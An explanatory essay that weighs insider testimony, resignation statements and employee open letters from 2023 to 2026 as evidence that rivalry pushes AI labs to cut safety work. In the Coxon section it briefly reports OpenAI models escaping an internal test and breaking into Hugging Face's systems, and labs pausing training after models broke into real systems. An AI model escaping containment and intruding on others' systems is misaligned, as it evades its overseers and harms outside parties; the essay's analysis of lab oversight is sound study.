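# Insider testimony and employee letters as evidence of race pressure inside AI labs

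## What insiders are asked to prove, and the kinds of testimony there are

Since 2023, a growing number of current and former employees of artificial intelligence companies have said publicly that competition makes the companies move faster than is safe. Some said so when they resigned, some in open letters, a few under oath, and many to reporters who agreed not to name them. All of these are insider testimony, meaning statements about a company's inner workings by people who work or have worked there.

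Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Each largely decides for itself when a model is ready, and outsiders see little of how it decides. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) wrote that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about their systems' risks and safeguards. They said the companies then had only weak duties to share it with governments and no duty to share it with civil society, and that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from disclosing it themselves. The information that companies do publish can come late. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024 but didn't publish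 the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's safety tests, until 8 August.

### Race pressure and schedule pressure

Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a date, whatever the reason for that date. Race pressure is pressure to go faster because of what rivals are doing, or what people expect them to do. A rival's launch is one of several possible sources of a deadline, and witnesses rarely say which one they mean.

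William Saunders, a researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024, said on a podcast that he had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". The Washington Post quoted the remark that July, in a report that the Sun Journal republished. In the quoted remark, Saunders mentions a deadline but no competitor. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, linked speed to competition when she told a Senate subcommittee that the companies' decisions are driven by "profit incentives and unrelenting market pressure to move faster than our competitors" (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*).

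A company can choose a launch date for financial reasons alone, without pressure from a competitor. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while competing with each other and trying to stay ahead of Chinese companies. If either had brought a launch forward that month, any of these pressures could have been the cause.

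The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company that picked a date to suit its own sales plan can move it alone, but one that picked the date to match a rival would fall behind by moving it, and may refuse to unless the rival moves too.

### The four claims

The complaint that racing makes AI dangerous bundles together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Staff feel rivalry with other companies.
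2. Rivals' moves set dates.
3. The company cut or hurried safety work to meet those dates.
4. Danger rose as a result.

Much of the argument is about safety testing, the checks a company runs on a model before release to see whether it could cause serious harm.

Suppose a tester at an invented company tells a reporter, "Everyone here talks about beating the other lab." If true, this shows that staff feel rivalry, but not that any test got shorter, since people can talk about a rival and still finish every check. Now suppose the tester says, "We planned three weeks for that test and got five days." This is direct evidence about the safety work, and a calendar could confirm it, but it doesn't explain why the time was cut. The other lab may have just announced a launch, or the chief executive may have already booked a venue for the company's own. To show that pressure from a rival caused the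 change, a witness would need to have been in the meeting where the date was moved, or to have the email that moved it.

Showing that danger rose is even harder, because it requires knowing what would have been found in the missing days. Five days might have been enough if the original plan was generous, and even three weeks might have missed the flaw.

Insiders often skip the middle of the list when they testify. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, and that they were "gambling with our lives". The first claim is about rivalry and the second is about danger. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure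 it operates under, not fake. He worked in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text, so he was well placed to observe the race but probably less well placed to observe release tests.

### Kinds of testimony

US courts require two things of an ordinary witness that are also useful outside court. Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Indiana University reproduces, requires personal knowledge of the matter. Rule 603 requires the witness to swear or affirm to tell the truth before testifying, and a witness who then lies risks a perjury charge. It also helps to ask whether anyone else could check the account against a calendar, a document or another witness. The ranking below, strongest at the top, is a rough judgement of the usual kinds of testimony for claims about dates and tests, and the middle rows could easily swap places.

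| Kind | First-hand knowledge | Penalty for lying | Chance of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn evidence | Required in court, looser before Congress | Perjury | Good: opposing lawyers, other witnesses |
| Leaked or court-released document | Usually, from people involved at the time | None | Good: dates and wording are on the page |
| Neutral memoir | Yes, for the writer's own team | None | Fair, where it gives detail |
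| Resignation statement | Usually | None | Poor: most are short and general |
| Anonymous source in the press | Varies, and the reader can't tell | None | Poor, unless it names a product or a date |
| Legal complaint | Often second-hand | Some, for baseless filings | Poor at first, better if a trial follows |
| Open letter | Not needed to sign | None | Names yes, events seldom |

Sworn testimony is most useful when it describes a particular conversation. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave a deposition (recorded questioning under oath) in Musk's lawsuit against the company. In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports her testimony that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board. Murati can swear to what Altman told her because she was there. An oath adds much less to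 a general judgment. Saunders was under oath in the Senate when he testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor", but a perjury charge over that statement seems unlikely because it names no model or date.

Internal documents have a different strength: their writers were talking to colleagues, not trying to persuade the public. The Musk trial brought out text messages from November 2023, just after the board dismissed Altman. Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered "Sam this is very bad", as Fortune (2026) reported. Because the texts record her answer, no one has to rely on her memory of it. But someone always chooses which documents to leak or show a jury, and other messages that would change how we read them may remain undisclosed.

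Memoirs by former employees with no grievance are rarer. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, left OpenAI in June 2025 and published a long blog post about working there a few weeks later. *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025) reported that he left because he was "craving a fresh start". He wrote that the seven-week sprint to build Codex, a coding assistant, was the "hardest I've worked in nearly a decade" (quoted in Gizmodo) and also one of the highlights of his career. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, found the post "crammed with detail" about OpenAI's internal culture that he had not seen anywhere else. French-Owen had little reason to exaggerate the strain, so his post is good evidence of schedule pressure. He did not allege that anyone cut a safety test, and the post is not evidence that anyone did.

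People who write resignation statements sign them and have usually seen at least part of what they describe, but the statements tend to leave out detail. When Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A reader learns why he left but almost nothing about which process gave way, or when. A large audience also doesn't make a statement more true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views and Leike's 6.1 million, though the two were much alike, and attributes the gap largely to timing and a public already hostile to data centres.

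Current employees who would lose their jobs for speaking openly talk to reporters anonymously instead. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Such accounts are often the most recent available. The reporter knows who the sources are and can weigh what they say, but readers can't tell how many of them witnessed the events and how many only heard about them from colleagues.

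A legal complaint gives one side's account. Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, OpenAI and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury sided against Musk in May 2026. For anyone studying race pressure, the complaint was less useful than the sworn testimony it led to from former executives and board members.

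Open letters rank last because people can sign one if they agree with it, even without specific knowledge. The text also has to be acceptable to every signer, so it tends to be general. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" but gives no example of a launch or a test. The letter had 1,134 signers on 28 July, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number later reached 1,171.

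The ranking nearly reverses, though, when the question is whether staff feel rivalry at all. A deposition shows one person's view, while a letter signed by more than a thousand people, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, shows that the feeling is common and that leaders share it. How people sign is also informative. Five of the thirteen signers of *A Right to Warn* still worked at a frontier developer, and four of those five withheld their names.

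Detail can also make an account much stronger evidence than its row in the table suggests. One of the most useful statements about GPT-4o came from an unnamed member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for severe risks. This person told the Washington Post that the evaluations took place in a single week, which was enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". Because the account named a product and a duration, OpenAI had a specific claim to answer, and a spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*. Outsiders could also compare the account with the published record. OpenAI dated its work with more than 100 outside testers from early March to late June 2024, so that part of the testing began well before the launch and ended after it. These dates don't settle what happened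 in the disputed week, but they narrow the argument in a way that isn't possible with a general remark about shiny products.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **May 2023:** Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaves Google in order to speak freely about AI risk.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
- **May 2024:** Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resign.
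- **4 June 2024:** Thirteen current and former employees publish *A Right to Warn*.
- **July 2024:** The Washington Post reports on the one-week testing of GPT-4o.
- **17 September 2024:** Saunders and Toner testify under oath to a Senate subcommittee.
- **July 2025:** French-Owen publishes his memoir of OpenAI.
- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team.
- **April–May 2026:** Former OpenAI executives and board members testify in Musk's lawsuit, which the jury rejects.
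- **July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers sign *Pacing the Frontier*.
- **8 September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- **24 November 2026:** Axios publishes Mills's report on fears about unreleased models.

There are three main ways to read this record. Some people think it shows companies trading safety for speed, since witnesses have said that managers hurried or cut the work that was supposed to catch dangerous models. Others see a trap that all the companies admit to, in which nearly everyone would like to go slower but nobody dares to do it alone. On this view, the testimony can be accurate even if nobody behaved badly. Sceptics answer that the record shows little beyond the views of those who speak, who are a small and unusual part of the workforce and seldom name a test that somebody skipped. Hardly anyone disputes that staff feel rivalry, but people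 disagree about how it affected dates and safety work.

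## The case that safety is being traded for speed: what departing researchers have said

Most of the researchers who have quit in protest think their companies gave up safety to move faster, and that rivalry was a large part of the reason. Their former jobs give this view much of its credibility. Several worked on making advanced AI safe, some for years, and one advised OpenAI's executives and board directly.

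A company can give up safety without canceling a test, by leaving its safety researchers short of computing power, delaying security fixes, or making it hard to publish research on risks, while its product teams get what they need. Departing researchers complain of these things more often than of shortened tests. The strongest version of the case is therefore about what a company prioritizes over several years, with the occasional rushed launch as a symptom of those priorities.

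### Safety work that came second

Jan Leike had been at OpenAI for about three years and was its head of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. When he announced his departure in May 2024, he first wrote only "I resigned", an announcement that Zvi collected with others from that month in *OpenAI*. He later explained in a thread that he had disagreed with the leadership about core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

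Another passage in the same thread is better evidence than the line about shiny products. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", the computing power needed to run experiments. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power the year before. This is first-hand testimony about a particular resource, and as head of the team, Leike was in a position to know whether the team received it. Five people familiar with the team's work backed up his account to a reporter, and said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

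Leike's statement is weaker as evidence of a race. He named no rival or launch date, and a company without competitors might still prefer to use its computing power for products it can sell. The team's research was also long-term, so depriving it of computing power could leave the company unprepared for later systems without shortening the tests for the next release.

A couple of days earlier, Sutskever had said in his farewell that he expected the company's AGI to be "both safe and beneficial". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) The two leaders of one team left in the same week with what look like opposite verdicts, but OpenAI was then asking departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, so any praise from that month is hard to interpret.

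William Saunders gave a fuller account, and gave it under oath. He had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, built the argument in steps:

1. A company could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years.
2. Such systems could carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's newest model, o1, could already help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.
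3. Developers might miss a capability like that unless they test rigorously. OpenAI pioneered some of this testing, but it has repeatedly put deployment first.
4. There is therefore a real risk that it will miss something important in a future system.

Saunders makes his accusation in the third step but gives no example. In his podcast remark about the shipping date, he adds that there was a deadline. Together, these statements are the most direct testimony from any of the departing researchers that OpenAI rushed safety work to meet dates, but they are general enough that OpenAI could respond with an equally general denial.

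He was much more specific about security. He testified that for "long periods" there were vulnerabilities that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. OpenAI's security records could confirm or refute that. If it's true, the company left serious vulnerabilities unfixed while telling the public that it took security seriously. Pressure from rivals may not have been the cause, since plenty of companies neglect security without it.

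Saunders also said that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". That matches Leike's complaint about computing power. Saunders used "we" when describing the team's work, so he was probably not just repeating Leike.

### Those who blamed the race

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024 and helped organise the *A Right to Warn* letter. He was blunter about competition than Leike or Saunders. He said in a New York Times report, republished by the NZ Herald, that OpenAI's people "are recklessly racing to be the first there". He extended the charge to other companies in a statement to the same effect carried by the New York Post (2024), saying they had "bought into the 'move fast and break things' approach".

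He later suggested how this happens to people who mean well. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that what counts as a reasonable opinion inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He was therefore not surprised that each company decides humanity would be better off if that company won, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". On this account, a safety team can be pushed aside without anyone ordering it, because staff come to see winning as the safe outcome and any delay as a risk.

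Kokotajlo is a strong witness to rivalry because he could hear how colleagues talked, but he was less able to see how the leadership made decisions. He thought Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had been "consolidating power" after the board crisis, though he admitted that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. He also put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or severely harm humanity at 70%. Someone who believes that will probably find almost any pace reckless, so the word "recklessly" is weaker evidence about OpenAI's schedule than it seems.

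He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying side was gaining influence over what was fit to publish.

Miles Brundage had a similar complaint. He left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness, and gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons. He had no obvious grudge. He had been among the first to sign the staff letter calling for Altman's return in 2023, and he called advising the executives and the board "essentially my dream job" in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He judged that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI.

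A company can be unready because the problem is hard, even if it isn't hurrying. Brundage made the link to competition separately, when he argued for cooperating with China on safety and wrote that a "zero-sum mentality increases the likelihood of corner-cutting on safety". He was describing a likelihood across the industry, which he had watched closely for years, and didn't say he had seen OpenAI cut a particular corner.

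Steven Adler gave the clearest account of how rivalry between labs is supposed to undermine safety. He left OpenAI in November 2024 after working on safety there for four years, and explained why the following January in posts that Fortune (2025) covered. Adler called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He wrote that no company had solved alignment, and that the faster they all raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. Even a company that sincerely wanted to be careful would face rivals who could cut corners to catch up, and this pushed everyone to speed up.

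Adler addresses the second claim, that rivals' moves determine release dates, which the others barely mention. He doesn't cite a specific launch or meeting, but there was an example that same week. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the new competitor "invigorating" and said openly that OpenAI would move up some of its releases in response. He didn't say what would happen to the tests, and a company can sometimes move up a release simply because it has already finished testing the model.

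### The February 2026 departures

In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. News outlets mostly reported the departures as a single story. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), for instance, described companies "moving too fast in the race to monetize artificial intelligence". The statements from those who left are much less consistent with one another.

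Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and had been at the company for more than two years when he resigned, planning to study poetry. His resignation letter of 9 February included the widely quoted line "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". But he attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", which, as Gizmodo pointed out, he didn't define. A footnote in the letter refers readers to a book on CosmoErotic Humanism.

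Sharma's word "pressures" could refer to a race between labs, but it could just as easily mean pressure to earn money or please customers, or the ordinary strain of a job that matters. Readers who already believe in the race will assume he meant the race. He named no rival, launch or test. A concrete example from him would have been strong evidence, because his team worked on safeguards, but he chose not to give one.

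Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay because the company had begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that she wrote that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor". OpenAI promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected such promises to erode because the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

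Like the researchers who left over safety, Hitzig argues that a company's promises give way to its incentives. The two arguments could be linked, since a company in an expensive race needs revenue. But her complaint was about revenue, and it isn't evidence of schedule pressure.

Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, who left xAI less than three years after co-founding it, did not accuse the company of trading away safety. Both posted friendly farewells, and Ba predicted that 2026 would be "the busiest (and most consequential) year for the future of our species". Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Half of xAI's founders had now left, which may well reflect what it was like to work there.

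None of the four helps to show that a company cut safety work to keep up with a rival, so adding them to the list only makes the case look bigger.

### Jacob Coxon

Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that, until September 2026, most public criticism from departing researchers had been aimed at OpenAI, and Anthropic had largely escaped it. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, changed that on 8 September with a thread of seven posts.

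Coxon spent most of his three years in pretraining at OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, cites a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it about two months, and critics have put it at six weeks. By any of these counts, he knew OpenAI far better than Anthropic, the company he was resigning from.

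*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's thread in full. The thread is more an argument than a report. Coxon wrote that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds people at nearly everything and helps to build its own successors. He said the people building it think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they admit this more freely in private than to the press. They carry on, he argued, for different reasons at each company. Many staff at OpenAI haven't really absorbed what is at stake. Staff at Anthropic have, but "they are locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly.

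He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that trying to "speedrun alignment" would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, partly because of an incident that July in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

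In the interviews that followed, however, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying that when rivals are pressing, "you have to cut corners" or leave out some of the oversight. According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he didn't believe it was currently cutting corners. He also told CNN that today's AI doesn't yet threaten civilisation.

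The thread and the interviews support different claims. Coxon is a good first-hand witness that staff feel rivalry, and an unusual one because he has worked at both companies he compared. He thought the feeling was overdone, telling Axios that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". His remark suggests that people inside Anthropic use the threat of a rival to justify pressing on, whether or not the rival is as close as they fear.

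He said nothing about whether rivals determined particular launch dates. "Get there first" describes an overall goal, and a company can have that goal without changing the date of any one launch.

Coxon's testimony is weak evidence that Anthropic has not cut safety work so far. He said he hadn't seen it happen, but a pretraining researcher with a few months at the company could easily miss a shortened release test. His "you have to cut corners" is a prediction based on incentives, and it may be a good one. People who quote the thread as a report that Anthropic cuts corners are misreading it, and Coxon corrected them himself within days.

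A better reading of Coxon, which also strengthens the first, is that his charge of irresponsibility doesn't depend on anyone skipping a step. A company building something that nobody knows how to control can complete every test on its list and still be reckless, because the tests can't show whether the system can be controlled. On that view, moving faster directly increases the danger, whether or not safety work is cut. Saunders had said something close to this two years earlier, when he told the Senate that the Superalignment team "had to figure it out as we went along". But the argument now depends on how dangerous future systems will be, and a researcher's word is much weaker evidence about that than about what happened inside the company.

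The companies' behaviour that summer doesn't settle whether they were trading safety for speed. According to Nolan, both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models broke into real systems. Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic had also recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Yet on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that in late August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The pauses show that a company can stop some things for a while, but Coxon's complaint was about the direction, which hadn't changed.

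Two colleagues still at the lab publicly agreed with parts of the thread, and Coxon gave up shares that would have vested two months later, but neither fact adds an observation about dates or tests. Gizmodo reported that he acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets, and Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same.

### The witnesses against the four claims

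A dash in the table means that the witness didn't address the claim.

| Witness | Position and time there | Spoke | 1. Staff feel rivalry | 2. Rivals set dates | 3. Safety work cut or hurried for dates | 4. Danger rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, head of alignment, about 3 years | May 2024 | – | – | Partly: short of computing power, no date named | Implied |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher, about 2 years | June and August 2024 | Yes | – | In general terms | Forecast |
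| William Saunders | OpenAI, technical staff, 3 years | September 2024 | Industry-wide incentives for speed | – | Yes, but no launch named | Forecast, plus past security holes |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, senior adviser, over 6 years | October 2024 | In general terms | – | A warning | Companies "not ready" |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety researcher, 4 years | January 2025 | Yes | In general terms | A warning | Forecast |
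| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research, over 2 years | February 2026 | – | – | Unspecified "pressures" | World "in peril", causes undefined |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, research scientist, 2 years | February 2026 | – | – | – (advertising) | – |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba | xAI, co-founders, under 3 years | February 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining, 4 months, after OpenAI | September 2026 | Yes, at both companies | – | Not seen at Anthropic, but feared | Forecast |

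The second column of claims is nearly empty, probably because of the witnesses' jobs. Researchers find out that a date has moved, but the executives who moved it are the ones who know the reason, and they seldom resign in protest. The third column depends heavily on Leike and Saunders, who both worked at OpenAI and left within three months of each other. Nobody in the table says from first-hand knowledge that Anthropic or xAI shortened safety work.

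### Departures as data

The departures themselves are also evidence, though of a cruder kind. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had started the year with about 30 people working on AGI safety and had about 16 left, a loss of nearly half. Those he named included John Schulman, a co-founder, and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. "It's not been like a coordinated thing," he told Goldman. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

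This count comes from Kokotajlo alone, who made it four months after he left OpenAI. By October, Fortune (2024) was reporting as fact that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, and others soon put the share at more than half. "Safety-focused" is also a broader category than the one Kokotajlo counted. His figure of 30 covered people working on the dangers of future, much more capable systems, and OpenAI employed others to work on the safety of products it already sold.

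Even so, the number is hard to dismiss. If a fifth of a team leaves in an ordinary year, a team of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, and this one lost 14. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. Whatever the reasons for the departures, the people who worried about AGI became a much smaller share of the company.

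The later record consists mostly of teams that OpenAI closed. In under two years it closed three whose work looked beyond the next product. It dissolved Superalignment in May 2024. In October it disbanded the AGI Readiness team, which Brundage led, and moved its staff to other teams. In February 2026, according to Tech Brew, it also disbanded and reassigned a seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader, Joshua Achiam, said that its research was "wrapping up" and became chief futurist.

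A closed team's work can continue elsewhere. Kokotajlo himself said that some of the AGI safety researchers who stayed had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to the company's board. The committee may not make up for the 14 researchers who left.

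The larger weakness is that a count of departures doesn't show why people left. Kokotajlo suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. Some had other motives, or said they did. Schulman went to Anthropic and wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Rivals were competing hard to hire these researchers, and the count doesn't distinguish those who took a better offer from those who left in despair. People also tend to leave a team once its leaders go, so 14 departures may reflect far fewer than 14 separate judgements about safety. Without turnover figures for OpenAI's product teams over the same eight months, it's impossible to tell how much of the loss was specific to safety.

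## The case that every company is caught in the same trap: employee letters and the executives who agree

Most of the researchers who quit in protest blamed the companies' executives. In 2026 many of those executives began saying publicly that they were worried too, and that no company could safely slow down alone. If they're right, the situation the companies share is mostly to blame, and replacing one chief executive with a more careful one would change little.

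Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, described this trap in a comment published alongside *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 employee letter. Gao wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", in which AI that builds better AI sets off a runaway process, and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Gao's colleague Jason Wolfe attributed this to competition, which favours whoever is "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected Wolfe's statement and many others in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic has made a similar argument as a company, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026) relays the remark in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a short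 commentary on an essay with the same title.

### How the trap works

Take two invented companies, Ash and Birch, which both think AI is advancing too fast. Each can slow down or keep its pace.

| | Birch slows down | Birch keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Ash slows down | Both get more time for safety work, and neither loses ground | Ash loses customers and influence, and the danger hardly falls |
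| Ash keeps its pace | Ash pulls ahead, and the danger falls somewhat | Both run the full risk |

If Ash expects Birch to keep its pace, slowing down would hurt Ash a lot and make the world hardly any safer, so Ash keeps going. Birch reasons the same way, so both end up in the bottom right of the table, though both would prefer the top left.

The way out of the trap depends on what Ash would do if it were certain that Birch was slowing down. If Ash would slow down too, the companies are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and trustworthy inspectors at both might be enough to solve it. But if Ash would use the chance to pull ahead, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need someone with the power to punish whichever of them breaks a deal.

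People who describe the trap seldom say which kind they mean. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate, which suggests he thinks assuring companies that their rivals would slow down too would solve much of the problem. Wolfe's remark suggests otherwise, because if competition rewards whoever takes the most risk, a company would be tempted to cheat even after its rivals had slowed.

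Either version would explain why companies go faster than their own leaders think wise, even if nobody skips a test.

### *A Right to Warn*, June 2024

Employees have published three letters relevant to this view since 2024. The earliest, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has thirteen signers and doesn't describe a trap.

The signers began with AI's benefits and then listed its risks, from deeper inequality to human extinction. In their one sentence about motive, they wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that the companies' own special governance structures won't change that. A company with no competitors would have the same incentives. The signers never mentioned a rival, a race, a launch date or a hurried test.

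The rest of the letter is about who can speak. The signers pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. They asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. It won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
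3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signers accepted that staff should try a proper anonymous channel first, once one exists.

Any company could adopt all four of the letter's principles without waiting for a competitor, so the letter doesn't fit well with the idea that no company can act alone. Readers who remember it as a protest against racing may be thinking of Daniel Kokotajlo's "move fast and break things" remark, which the New York Post included in its story about the letter. He made that remark separately from the letter the others signed.

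Some readers were disappointed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group offered few details. A critic writing in *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, had expected warnings about the technology but found former employees "worried about a piece of paper they signed".

The "Right to Warn" letter matters a great deal for evidence about schedules because its signers wanted conditions under which employees could disclose the missing details. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, by William Saunders, one of the signers, separates trade secrets, which another company could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. A meeting where executives moved a launch date would normally fall into the second group. The letter's fourth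 principle would therefore have let an employee describe that meeting in public if it bore on risk and the other channels had failed.

### *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026

The second letter came out of a dispute over military contracts. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon was meanwhile negotiating with Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Employees of those two companies wrote the letter to urge their leaders to refuse as well.

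These signers described companies being played off against each other, more plainly than anyone in the other two letters. They wrote that the government was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They added that the tactic works only if nobody knows where the others stand, and that they were publishing the letter to create a shared understanding of where each stood. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines* counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* later reported a total approaching a thousand.

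This is almost exactly an assurance game. But the pressure came from a customer, and the argument was about what the models may be used for, not how fast to build them, so the letter is not evidence about launch dates. On race pressure, it shows only that hundreds of people at two rival companies thought fear that a competitor would concede could sway their own leaders.

Speed is also a harder problem than contracts. A company will probably find out if its rival signs a deal with the Pentagon, but it has no comparable way to find out whether the rival has slowed its research, and an open letter doesn't give it one.

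### *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026

The signers of the third letter asked for help with roughly that problem. They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this wasn't guaranteed. They said the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a "real risk" that capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society, they wrote, "may need the option to buy time". They added that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to "unilaterally slow that acceleration".

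"That acceleration" refers to AI progress speeding up as AI takes over the research, known as recursive self-improvement. So the signers were describing pressure to keep research accelerating rather than to meet a product release date.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, meaning deliberately controlling its speed across companies, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

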